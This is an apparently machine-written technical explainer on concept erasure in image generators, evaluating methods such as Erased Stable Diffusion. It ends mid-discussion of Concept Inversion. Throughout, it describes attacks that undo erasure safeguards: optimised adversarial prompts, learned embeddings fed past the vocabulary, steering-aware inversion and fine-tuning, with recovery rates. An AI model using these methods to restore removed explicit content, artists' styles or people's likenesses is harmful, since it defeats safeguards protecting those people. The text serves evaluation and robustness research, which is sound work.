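# Concept erasure in image generators: why similarity metrics pass models that attacks can undo

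## Image generators, concept erasure and the scores used to judge it

Concept erasure edits a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. The concept may be an artist's style, a particular person, an object such as a garbage truck, or a whole category of content. Most methods date from 2023 or later, after open text-to-image models came into wide use.

Researchers usually judge an edited generator, or erased model, by scoring the images it makes from ordinary prompts. These prompts are not designed to get around the edit, and typically put the concept's name in a template ("a photo of a garbage truck"). Other researchers attack erased models by searching for odd prompts or artificial inputs, or by training the model a little further, and the concept often returns. The same model can pass one kind of test and fail the other, which leaves open which tests a model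 must pass before anyone can claim the concept has been removed. Privacy researchers have an older version of this dispute about de-identification, which means altering data so that nobody can identify the people in it.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most erasure experiments, has three parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The noise predictor, a large neural network, does the generating.

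To train the noise predictor, developers take a captioned image, compress it into a latent, and add a known amount of random noise. The network then estimates the noise from the noisy latent, the caption and the step number. Training minimizes the squared difference between the estimate and the noise added, a simplified objective that comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of that estimate, and repeats this over many steps until a clean latent remains for the autoencoder to expand. The ability to generate garbage trucks lies in the network's weights rather than in stored pictures. It is spread over many weights that are also used for other subjects, so nobody can delete it like a file.

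The text encoder usually comes from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions to give matching pairs similar vectors. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 49,000, and each token has its own vector, called an embedding. A website user who types prompts can use only these embeddings, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can feed in any vector, including ones that match no token.

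The prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers inside the noise predictor, a design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced. Each position in the noisy latent yields a query vector, and each token of the prompt yields a key and a value. The layer compares the query with every key, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to that position. At a patch that is becoming a wheel, "truck" can therefore get a large weight and "sunset" almost none. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) describes these layers as a gateway to the prompt and reports that other layers help to draw a car whether or not the word "car" appears. Editing the cross-attention layers may therefore break the link between an object's name and its image while leaving much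 of the model's ability to draw the object.

One more device strengthens the prompt's influence. At every step the program asks for two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt c and one with an empty prompt ∅, and combines them:

ε̃(z, c) = ε(z, ∅) + α · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here z is the current latent and the bracketed term is the difference that the prompt makes. With α = 1 the formula gives the plain prompted estimate, and a larger α pushes further in the prompt's direction. This is classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022) write it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* as (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z, ∅), which is the same formula with α = 1 + w. One network can supply both estimates because they blanked out the condition at random during training. Stronger guidance gave them better individual images but less variety. Some erasure methods, including Erased Stable Diffusion,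 reuse the bracketed term with its sign reversed.

Newer generators such as FLUX replace the noise predictor with a transformer that predicts a velocity, the direction from noise towards an image. Text embeddings still guide the generation. *MOSAIC* (Ko, Kim and Lee, 2026) points out that most erasure methods were built for the older design and do not carry over directly.

### What people want erased, and why they edit the weights

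Gandikota and colleagues describe three kinds of target for erasure: sexually explicit content, the styles of working artists, and whole classes of object. Artists had already sued the makers of Stable Diffusion over imitation of their work. Objects matter less, but they are convenient test cases because a standard image classifier can detect whether a picture contains a church or a parachute.

Some safeguards take little computation because they leave the model's weights unchanged. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocked flagged images after generation, but users could switch it off because the code and weights were public. Steering the model away from a concept during generation has the same weakness. Retraining on filtered data does change the weights, but it takes far more computation. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained this way, took 150,000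 GPU-hours. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, Gandikota and colleagues found that a detector of explicit content still flagged 417 of version 2.0's images, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

Editing the weights promises a change that travels with the model at a small fraction of that cost. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe two main ways of doing it. Fine-tuning methods train the model further until its noise estimate for the unwanted text ("Van Gogh") matches the original model's estimate for a harmless substitute ("artist"). Closed-form methods get a similar effect in one calculation, by solving a least-squares problem for new cross-attention matrices. (Kim and Qi also count interventions during generation as erasure, though these leave the weights alone.)

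In its basic form, the objective specifies how the model should respond to text that names the concept, but not how it should respond to other inputs that used to produce the same pictures. Whether those inputs also stop working has to be tested, and the result depends heavily on the test used.

### Five ways to score an erased model

**LPIPS** compares two images, for instance the pictures that the original and the erased model make from the same prompt and the same starting noise. It runs both through an image-recognition network, takes the normalised activations at several layers, weights each channel, averages the squared differences over positions, and adds up the results. Zero means no difference. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) calibrated it on a collection of 484,000 human judgments, most of them about which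 of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. People were consistent with one another 73.9% of the time. Standard networks matched human choices 67 to 69% of the time, and older pixel-based formulas about 63%. The patches measured only 64 by 64 pixels, partly to keep the subject of a picture from influencing the answer. This suits judgments of blur and compression, but it means that when LPIPS is used to judge erasure, a truck in a new colour, seen from a new angle, can produce a large distance even though the picture still shows a truck.

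**FID**, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. A network called Inception turns every image into a list of features, and the score compares the mean m and covariance C of those features in the two sets:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and a lower score means the two sets of images are more alike. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the score and computed it with 50,000 generated images. Erasure papers often use fewer. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026), for example, uses 10,000 and compares them with real photographs. The score depends on the number of images and the reference set, so comparisons between papers mean little.

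FID is also almost unrelated to whether a concept has been erased. In *FlowErase-OPD*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a FLUX generator after an attempt to erase twelve concepts at once. Its FID was 13.65, much better than the unedited generator's 21.98, but a detector still flagged explicit content 482 times in its images, compared with 602 times before the edit.

**CLIP score** compares an image with a text. CLIP turns each into a vector, and the score is 2.5 · max(cos, 0), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Erasure papers tend to print figures around 31, evidently the plain cosine times 100. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed the score for judging captions, where it agreed with human ratings better than earlier measures that needed reference captions. In an experiment that bears directly on erasure, they took captions in which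 a single noun phrase had been swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and checked whether the true caption scored higher. It did in 87.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. That is good for an automatic score, but in roughly one pair in eight the wrong caption scored at least as high as the true one.

**Detector rate** is the share of generated images in which a classifier finds the concept. It measures erasure more directly than the other scores, but it depends on what counts as finding the concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses several rules. A church or a garbage truck counts only if it is the classifier's top guess. An artist's style counts if the artist's name is anywhere in the top ten. For five other objects, a vision-language model answers yes or no. Under the first rule, a small church behind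 a large crowd may well go uncounted.

**Human rating** is the slowest of the five, which keeps the samples small. Gandikota and colleagues showed participants five real works by an artist and one other image, and asked them to rate the similarity from 1 to 5. The method suits artistic styles because no classifier offers an obvious ground truth for them.

### Two jobs for the same numbers

A concept erasure paper has to show that the target concept is gone and that the model still generates other concepts properly. Several scores are used for both tests, but if a higher score is better in one, a lower score is better in the other.

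| Score | What it compares | Good result on prompts for the erased concept | Good result on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Two images, before and after the edit | Higher | Lower |
| FID | Two sets of images | Seldom used | Lower |
| CLIP score | An image and a text | Lower, against the concept's name | Higher, against the prompt |
| Detector rate | Images and a classifier's categories | Lower | Higher, for concepts meant to stay |
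| Human rating | An image and real examples | Lower likeness | Likeness or quality unchanged |

Kim and Qi define "erasure success rate" as the share of images that still show the concept, so lower is better, but Ko and colleagues use the same name for a measure where higher is better.

Researchers usually compute FID and CLIP score over thousands of general captions, few of which are close to the erased concept, so the scores can fail to reveal damage to related concepts. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, found that several methods for removing garbage trucks also left the model unable to draw a tow truck. That loss barely changes an average over captions about kitchens and beaches.

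The limits on the first job are more serious. On ordinary prompts, all five scores measure how the model responds when someone asks for the concept in the expected way. A model will therefore pass whether it has lost the ability to draw a garbage truck or only the connection between the words "garbage truck" and that ability.

### Attack success rate and three levels of access

Researchers use attacks to try to tell those two cases apart. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack makes the erased model produce the concept, as judged by a detector. The detector can be the same one used for the ordinary detector rate, but the inputs come from a deliberate search. An attack success rate means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, can access and can change. Threat models for image generators have three main levels.

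At the lowest level of access, the attacker can submit only text. An adversarial prompt found by an optimisation procedure may look like gibberish and still bring the erased concept back. Papers often sort such attacks into "black-box" and "white-box". *EraseFlow* (2025) bases the distinction on whether the attacker has access to the model's weights or internal representations. This access matters for finding the prompt, but using it requires only text input. Kim and Qi describe Ring-A-Bell, which evolves prompts using a text encoder alone and never touches the image model, and UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches with the help of the noise predictor. Both attacks produce a string that anyone can type, so a prompt found by someone with a private copy of the weights may also work on a public website that runs the same model.

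At the middle level, the attacker can't change the weights but can bypass the vocabulary by optimising a vector, called a learned embedding, and feeding it in where a word's embedding would go. This gives the attacker a far larger space to search than typed prompts do. The attacker must either run the model themselves or use a service that accepts raw vectors. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) lists other ways to get around the prompt without changing the weights, such as arithmetic on concepts and inversion from an example image.

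At the highest level, the attacker changes the weights by training the erased model further. Such training need not be an attack. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, consider users who download an erased model and fine-tune it for their own purposes on material unrelated to the erased concept. They want "erasure persistence" added to the two usual criteria, suppression of the target and preservation of the rest. When the training material does include the concept, a test needs a comparison with a model that never had it, because anyone with enough pictures of garbage trucks can teach a generator to draw them.

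The fair level of attacker access to assume depends on how the model is released. Kim and Qi call access to the diffusion model's internals rare in real-world scenarios, though useful for stress-testing. That seems right for a company that keeps its model behind a website. It is a weak reason to discount such attacks on a model with public weights, because everyone who downloads one has all three levels of access from the first day. The argument for editing weights instead of filtering outputs also began from public release, since filters fail when users have the code. A method promoted for surviving release should therefore be tested against the stronger attackers too.

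### What papers reported in 2026

The older scores are still in use. Ko and colleagues (May 2026) report an erasure success rate, CLIP similarity to the concept's name, several measures of consistency and FID, but their metrics include no attacks. Many papers from the same year do report attack results alongside FID and CLIP score, including *HyperErase* and the paper by Sun and colleagues. Li and colleagues report two adversarial-prompt attacks along with both scores, before and after fine-tuning.

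Papers use "attack success rate" for different measurements, so the term needs checking each time. In *ScaleErasure* (2026), it is the percentage of generated images that a classifier still assigns to the unsafe concept, which is a detector rate. Sun and colleagues use it for real attacks on explicit content, and also for objects, both wanted and unwanted.

Saha and colleagues' results for garbage trucks show how much the extra columns can matter. They compared Concept Ablation, a fine-tuning method from 2023, with their own method, PARSE. On direct prompts, both lowered the detector rate from 96.20% in the unedited model to 0.00%. Both had an FID of 14.42, and their CLIP scores were 31.23 and 31.29, so those figures give no basis for choosing between them. A search for adversarial prompts also showed little difference, bringing the truck back in 3.10% of attempts against Concept Ablation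 and in none against PARSE. With learned embeddings, the rates were 92.72% for Concept Ablation and 8.58% for PARSE. PARSE searches for learned embeddings during the edit and removes the ones it finds. That doesn't account for Concept Ablation's high rate, but it means the 8.58% may understate PARSE's vulnerability to other kinds of attack.

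## Erased Stable Diffusion: the evidence offered in 2023

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is a fine-tuning method that Gandikota and colleagues released in March 2023. It needs no training images, only a few words that name the concept, and it is still a common baseline, as in *FlowErase-RL* (2026). The researchers tested it on artistic styles, explicit content and objects, and drew a very strong conclusion from the results.

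### From noise estimates to a training target

The method starts from a wish about probabilities. Write P\*(x) for the probability that the original model produces image x, and P\*(c | x) for the probability that x counts as an example of concept c. The edited model should make an image less likely the more clearly it shows c:

P(x) ∝ P\*(x) / P\*(c | x)^η

The exponent η sets the strength of the edit, and at η = 0 nothing changes. Nobody can compute these probabilities for a real image, but a diffusion model does give access to their slopes. So take the logarithm, use Bayes' rule to replace P\*(c | x) with P\*(x | c) · P(c) / P\*(x), and differentiate with respect to the image. P(c) is the same for every image and drops out:

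∇log P(x) = ∇log P\*(x) − η · [∇log P\*(x | c) − ∇log P\*(x)]

Each gradient points towards more probable images. Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, makes the gradient at a given noise level proportional to the model's estimate of the noise. The factor is the same in every term, so it cancels, and noise estimates can take the place of gradients:

target = ε\*(z, ∅) − η · [ε\*(z, c) − ε\*(z, ∅)]

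This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with −η in place of α. Suppose that at one position in the latent the original model estimates the noise as 0.5 with an empty prompt and 0.8 with "Van Gogh", so the prompt contributes 0.3. Ordinary guidance multiplies that contribution by α and adds it to 0.5, while ESD at η = 1 subtracts it from 0.5, which gives a target of 0.2.

Training uses two copies of the noise predictor, one of them frozen. At each of 1,000 steps, the copy under edit produces a partly denoised latent from the prompt c. The frozen copy estimates the noise in it twice, with c and without, and the program combines the two estimates into the target. An update then moves the edited copy's own estimate for c towards that target. *FlowErase-RL* writes the loss out as a squared distance:

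L = E ‖ε(z, c) − target‖²

The derivation and the loss don't quite match. The derivation's opening formula contains no prompt, so it would make Van Gogh-like images rarer whatever the user typed. The loss corrects the model's estimate for c, using latents also generated from c. Training changes the response to other prompts only because the model uses the same weights for them.

### Which weights to change

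How far the edit spreads depends on which weights it changes. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, while ESD-u changes all the other layers of the noise predictor. When the target was Van Gogh, ESD-u also removed parts of his style from images in other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues write that ESD-x removed it "specifically when his name is mentioned in the prompt".

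Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for styles, explaining on their project page that some artists may want their styles to stay in the model while others want theirs removed. They recommend ESD-u for explicit content and objects, which can appear in a picture even when the prompt doesn't name them.

So ESD-x is deliberately narrow. That seems a reasonable answer to an artist who complains that strangers get convincing imitations by typing the artist's name into prompts. That narrowness is harder to reconcile with the abstract, where Gandikota and colleagues write that ESD removes concepts permanently and "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". They kept that sentence in the conference version, but used the softer "cannot be easily circumvented" in the introduction and "not easy to circumvent" on the project page.

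ESD has an advantage over output filters and steering during generation because the edited model has no separate safety component to remove. But the claim in the abstract covers anything a person with the weights might try, including searching for unusual inputs and training the model further, and the 2023 experiments include neither.

### Styles, explicit content and objects

To test style removal, the authors used ESD-x to erase ten artists or series one at a time, then used LPIPS to compare the edited model's pictures with the original model's. For Van Gogh, the distance was 0.35 on prompts for the erased style and 0.23 on prompts for other styles. The distance was larger for the erased style in all ten cases. The gap was widest for the series *Ajin: Demi-Human* (0.46 against 0.15) and narrowest for Caravaggio (0.31 against 0.21).

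The human study is more persuasive. Thirteen people each gave about 170 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how confident they were that an image was by a particular artist. The study covered four contemporary artists and the *Ajin* series. Real works averaged 3.85, works by a similar human artist 3.16, and the unedited model's imitations 3.21. After ESD-x, the average fell to 1.12. Two methods that do not change the model's weights were less effective. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the generation process, averaged 2.00, and a negative prompt containing the artist's name averaged 2.22.

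Each of these averages comes from roughly 245 ratings, and a drop from 3.21 to 1.12 is far too large to be due to chance. Erasing one artist may also have weakened imitations of others, which scored 2.92, but the error margins for 2.92 and 3.21 overlap. Every prompt in the study named the artist, in templates such as "Art by [artist]".

For explicit content, the authors used ESD-u and the benchmark of 4,703 prompts. The number of flagged images fell 83%, from 796 to 134. Many of these prompts never mention the concept, so this test is harder than the one for styles. Raising η to 3 or 10 increased the reduction to 88% or 92%, but it also did more damage to unrelated images. A classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects dropped by 7% at η = 1, 14% at η = 3 and 34% at η = 10.

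The authors checked general quality on 30,000 captions of everyday scenes. The edited model had an FID of 13.68, better than the unedited model's 14.50. They suggest, probably correctly, that this is because the reference photographs contain no nudity, so the output of a model that produces less of it is closer to them. At η = 3, the FID was worse, at 17.27. The CLIP score barely changed, from 0.1592 to 0.1585. That difference of 0.0007 tells us very little, because real photographs scored 0.1561 against the same captions, lower than the output of every generator in the comparison.

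"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" tests object erasure with ten ESD-u models, each with a different class erased from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet categories. Each model generated 500 images per class from the template "an image of a [class name]", and an image counted as containing the object if a standard classifier's top guess was that class.

| Erased class | Accuracy on it, before | After | Accuracy on the other nine, before | After |
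|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 75.8% | 49.4% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 10.4% | 77.4% | 51.5% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 23.8% | 76.0% | 65.4% |
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 78.7% | 71.6% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 78.2% | 63.2% |

The average hides a wide spread. French horns all but disappeared, though the other nine classes suffered badly, and churches mostly survived.

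Gandikota and colleagues report a trade-off between erasing a concept completely and preserving other concepts. They also show cases in which ESD removed only distinctive details, such as the crosses on churches or the ribs of parachutes, and left the rest of the object. A classifier that relies on ribs to recognise a parachute may miss a canopy without them. If so, the 23.8% figure understates how many parachutes remained. The limitations section covers incomplete erasure and side effects, but not attempts to recover an erased concept.

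### What a change in LPIPS can show

The calculation of the 0.35 uses no paintings by Van Gogh, so another convincing Van Gogh with the trees in a different place could have scored just as high. A useful baseline would be the distance between two images that the unedited model generates from the same prompt with different starting noise, but the paper does not report one. The 0.23 on other styles is a partial control, and it suggests that much of the 0.35 is drift that the edit causes regardless of style.

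The human ratings partly fill this gap, because raters compared the pictures with real art. Together, the two measurements are good evidence that ESD-x pictures no longer look like the artist's work when the prompt contains the artist's name. But both measure only outputs, so they don't show whether the model can no longer imitate the artist or just doesn't do so for those prompts.

### A model that only blocks the name

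If a developer retrained Stable Diffusion's text encoder so that "Van Gogh" produced exactly the vectors that "artist" used to produce, and left the noise predictor and the vectors for all other text unchanged, nobody would say that the model had lost Van Gogh's style. Yet the edit would be in the model's weights, so it would be distributed with the model, and there would be no filter to switch off.

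On the 2023 tests for styles, it would do better than ESD-x. Its pictures for Van Gogh prompts would differ from the original model's and would not resemble any particular artist's work. On prompts for other styles, its pictures would be identical to the original's, so its LPIPS would be exactly 0, compared with 0.23 for ESD-x. Imitations of other artists would keep their score of 3.21. The same trick with "garbage truck" and "object" should bring accuracy on garbage trucks to about zero and leave accuracy on the other nine classes at 77.4%, whereas ESD-u cut it to 51.5%. FID would hardly change. But anyone could still type "starry night painting" and get what the original model gives.

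The explicit-content benchmark would expose a block on a single word, since such a block does nothing about prompts that never use the word. The fall from 796 to 134 is therefore the best evidence in the paper that ESD-u also affects prompts that don't name the concept.

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) built something close to this imaginary model in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which introduced Concept Ablation and came out in the same month as ESD. In one variant, they fine-tuned only the text embedding. This removed specific characters such as R2D2 at least as well as the cross-attention version when the prompt was spelled correctly, but the character came back when its name contained a small spelling mistake.

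They were also much more cautious about their results. After they ablated Van Gogh's style, the model could still paint *Starry Night* from the painting's title, and they warned that overwriting a concept does not guarantee that "a different, distant text prompt" won't produce it. They also warned that a user with the weights could put the concept back, and that even a user without them might find a working prompt by optimisation. The two methods were similar and appeared in the same month, but the papers made opposite claims about what users could undo.

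Gandikota and colleagues offer some evidence that ESD does more than block names. They used ESD-x to erase five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then prompted for the tower by name. The unedited model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. They mention similar results when they erased the name and tested the paraphrases, but give no numbers. They conclude that the method responds to underlying meaning rather than overfitting to particular words. The experiment rules out a pure block on words, but nearly half of the towers remained, so a user can still get around much of the edit by changing the wording.

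Later work on styles is less favourable to ESD. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) tested eleven methods on four artists, using prompts that named the artist and prompts that described the style without the name. A language model wrote the second kind, and the researchers kept those that made the original model produce the style. Both scores run from 0 to 1, higher is better, and an image in which the style still appears counts as 0. ESD scored 0.953 when the prompt named the artist, which confirms the 2023 finding for named artists, but 0.178 when it didn't, the lowest of the eleven methods on that kind of prompt. The two scores weight successes by different measures of similarity, so the gap isn't purely a difference in success rates, but the weighting is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Most of the methods scored near 1 on the usual checks with unrelated captions,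 so those checks did little to distinguish them.

Fuchi and Takagi also found that the Imagenette classes are easy to erase. Many methods that erased gas pumps and golf balls well did poorly on cats, dogs and frogs, and ESD's score on named objects was only 0.485. The 12.6% average from 2023 may therefore overstate how well the method works, even on direct prompts.

### From an average to the worst prompt

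A detector rate estimates the probability that an erased model draws the concept, averaged over the prompts the researchers chose. The claim that nobody can circumvent the edit concerns the highest probability that any prompt, embedding or change to the weights could produce.

An average puts only a weak limit on the maximum. If the average over N equally weighted prompts is a, no single prompt can have a probability above N · a. For ESD-u on the explicit-content benchmark, a is 134 / 4,703, or 2.8%, so N · a is 134. Since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, this limit excludes nothing. The result is compatible with 134 prompts that work every time and 4,569 that never do. The average places no limit on prompts outside the benchmark.

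Even a perfect score would be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 500 images from one template contain no garbage truck. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing none in 500 independent images would be (1 − p)^500. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.006, so with 95% confidence the rate is below about 0.6%. Medical researchers approximate this limit as 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same limit but warns that detecting no events does not show that a treatment is free of the effect, and it recommends asking how thorough the detection was. The same question applies to a classifier that can miss a parachute without ribs.

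The 0.6% applies only to the process that produced the 500 images, which was one template with random starting noise. With 50,000 images the limit would shrink to 0.006%, still for the same template. The name-blocking model would pass this larger test too, while a description of a large vehicle that collects household waste might work on it as well as it ever did. More samples make the estimate for the tested prompts more precise and add no information about the others. (ESD-u's best class, French horn, had 2 hits in 500, so this generous case goes beyond anything in the 2023 results.)

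In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in language models, which may answer billions of queries after being tested on a few thousand. They call p(x) the elicitation probability and use a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast its maximum over as many as 90,000. A forecast that fitted a curve to all the test queries was too low 72% of the time, while one that used only the ten riskiest was too low 34% of the time. The worst case is therefore partly predictable if researchers look at the extremes of the test set rather than its average. But the forecast assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, which is not true when someone searches for a prompt that works.

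Researchers can learn about the maximum only by searching for prompts that bring the concept back. If one prompt does so in 90% of images, the maximum is at least 90%, whatever the average was. A search that finds nothing proves much less, because a better search might succeed, but it is still evidence about the maximum rather than the average. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an erased model as one that should not generate the concept "under any test-time interaction". One image of the concept is enough to show that a model fails this definition, though no finite set of images can confirm that a model meets it. The paper cites the ESD paper's prompts as an example of a fixed set with limited coverage.

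Two of ESD's four authors have since moved towards this view. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, classes both ESD-x and ESD-u as methods that steer a model away from a concept but may leave its underlying ability to generate that concept in place. One reason for this classification is that optimised inputs had brought the erased concepts back.

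## Concept Inversion: learned embeddings against seven erasure methods

Within months of ESD, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, searched for learned embeddings that would make erased concepts reappear without changing the models' weights. They named the attack Concept Inversion and ran it on seven methods, by their count every one published for Stable Diffusion up to 19 September 2023. They concluded that erasing concepts after training gives "a false sense of security".

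### Textual inversion

The search procedure came from textual inversion, a method for personalising generated images. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced it so that people could include their own belongings, such as a particular mug or a childhood toy that no caption describes well. The method takes three to five pictures of the object and finds an embedding for a made-up word, S\*. A user can then ask for "an oil painting of S\*", and the model handles S\* like any other word.

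The search repeats the model's own training procedure on these pictures, with S\* in a neutral caption, but adjusts only the embedding v:

v\* = arg min over v of E ‖n − ε(z, c(v))‖²

Here n is the added noise, z is the noisy latent, and c(v) is the text encoder's output for the caption with v in place of S\*. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, v is a list of 768 numbers, and the noise predictor's roughly 860 million weights all stay fixed.

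### What the attacker may do

Pham and colleagues assume an attacker who has the erased model's weights and all its other components, knows which erasure method the developer used, can find example images of the concept (for instance, through an image search), and has a fair amount of computing power. The attacker cannot modify the weights.

That last condition is odd for a real attacker, because anyone who holds the weights can also train them. Pham and colleagues include it because fine-tuning on enough pictures would trivially restore a concept. It serves as an experimental control, ensuring that the model generates every image with the weights the erasure left behind. In the ICLR version, Pham and colleagues (2024) concede that the scenario has limited practicality and defend the attack as a way to study what erasure does to a model.

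### The seven methods

Five of the methods change the model's weights.

- ESD trains the model to move away from the concept when the prompt names it.
- Unified Concept Editing (UCE) computes new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers in one step. The concept's text then produces a different output, while a list of protected concepts changes as little as possible.
- Selective Amnesia trains the model to produce substitute images for the concept's name. It penalises changes to weights that matter for other images, and it rehearses those other images during training. For objects, Pham and colleagues used kangaroos as the substitute.
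- Forget-Me-Not trains the model until the concept's tokens get almost no weight in the attention layers. *Forget-Me-Not* (2023) includes an optional inversion step of its own, for concepts that are hard to put into words.
- Ablating Concepts, or Concept Ablation, trains the model to treat the concept's name like an "anchor" concept. The anchor for objects was again a kangaroo.

The other two steer each generation and leave the weights as they were.

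- A negative prompt puts the unwanted concept where the guidance formula normally has the empty prompt, so that every step moves away from it.
- Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts a safety term from the guidance. The size of the term depends on the step and on how close the prompt comes to the concept. It has four strengths, and the main results use the medium one.

Pham and colleagues' conference slides list plain textual inversion as enough against all five weight-editing methods. It failed against the two steering methods, so they changed the objective to account for the steering. Against a negative prompt, for example, they search for an embedding whose steered noise estimate equals the one ordinary guidance would give for the concept's name. The unchanged weights still supply that estimate. Success shows that a user can get around the steering, but it is not evidence about removal, because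 a negative prompt removes nothing from the model.

### What came back

All the experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each concept, the researchers generated images from a template containing its name, and then from the same template with the learned embedding in place of the name. For objects, they followed the ESD paper's test on the ten Imagenette classes, with 500 images each time. For faces, they used two film actors and a celebrity detector, again with 500 images. For styles, they ran a human study like ESD's, in which 50 people gave 96 ratings each. The search had 30 example pictures for an object, 25 for a face and 6 for a style. (A fourth category, explicit content, also came back.)

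Pham and colleagues report that, on average across the seven methods, object detection rose from 9.89% to 57.94%, celebrity detection from 8.15% to 67.13%, and the style rating from 1.31 to 3.7. The table gives some of the results behind these averages. Each cell shows the detector rate with the concept's name, then with the learned embedding.

| Method | Garbage truck | Church | Average of ten objects | Average of two actors |
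|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model (name only) | 83.2% | 79.6% | 77.9% | 90.9% |
| ESD | 0.8% → 57.0% | 0.8% → 87.4% | 0.2% → 60.1% | 0.4% → 60.7% |
| UCE | 16.4% → 89.6% | 10.0% → 82.2% | 2.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 62.3% |
| Selective Amnesia | 12.6% → 35.4% | 56.2% → 65.6% | 10.6% → 40.3% | 4.8% → 67.1% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 6.4% → 69.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 44.6% | 0.3% → 47.0% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.0% → 79.4% | 0.4% → 72.6% | 0.04% → 45.5% | 1.9% → 76.6% |
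| Negative prompt | 39.4% → 84.6% | 25.4% → 78.4% | 28.6% → 76.2% | 44.7% → 73.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 19.8% → 94.8% | 20.6% → 72.0% | 23.0% → 79.5% | 5.0% → 72.3% |

The published average for the seven face results after the attack is 67.13%, but the values in the table average 65.6%. The higher figure is the mean for ESD, UCE, the negative prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion alone.

Those four are also the methods that Pham and colleagues kept in the main text of the ICLR version, where the averages are higher: 13.68% to 68.8% for objects, 12.52% to 67.13% for faces, and 1.31 to 3.85 for styles. They are higher because the three methods with the lowest recovery on objects were moved to the appendix, not because the attack became stronger. The results for each object and face are the same in both versions.

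Both sets of averages include the two steering methods, so they are not ideal for judging whether editing the weights removes a concept. Without those methods, the average rises from 3.5% to 50.0% for objects and from 1.5% to 62.7% for faces. The object result is weaker than the headline figure, but the change is still very large for an attack that leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The models were also reasonably well erased before the attack. Pham and colleagues trained their own ESD models for objects, and these drew a church in 0.8% of images, compared with 54.2% in ESD's original paper. Ablating Concepts did best on ordinary prompts, producing no garbage trucks in 500 images, but with a learned embedding in the same template it drew one in 79.4% of images. Selective Amnesia did worst of the five weight-editing methods on ordinary prompts, yet after the attack it drew the erased objects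 least often on average. The usual detector rate was therefore a poor guide to which of these models would resist the attack.

### Where the attack failed

The table in Pham and colleagues' paper doesn't support the word "fully" in their claim that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented". Against Forget-Me-Not, the detector rate stayed at 0.0% for churches and English springer spaniels, and reached only 0.2% for chain saws. Against Selective Amnesia, the rate for the tench, a fish, rose only from 10.2% to 16.0%, far below the unedited model's 79.6%.

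Some of the attack's failures are only weak evidence that the erasure methods work. The Forget-Me-Not models that resisted the attack were also bad at drawing unrelated things. The published code for that method covered only faces, so Pham and colleagues had to choose the training settings for objects themselves, and adjusted them until the erasure looked effective. They may have trained those models for too long. Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum strength was the hardest setting to get around, but it could change the whole content of a picture.

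Other low numbers occur because the unedited model rarely produces the object. Against ESD, the attack brought cassette players back in 6.2% of images, nearly matching the unedited model's 6.4% when the prompt names them.

### Could the embedding smuggle the concept in?

The attack gives the model information about the concept. To attack a model whose concept of a garbage truck was erased, it learns v from 30 pictures of garbage trucks. If the 768 numbers in v can hold enough information about how a garbage truck looks, even a model that had completely lost the concept would draw one, and the attack's success would not show whether the erasure left any of the concept behind.

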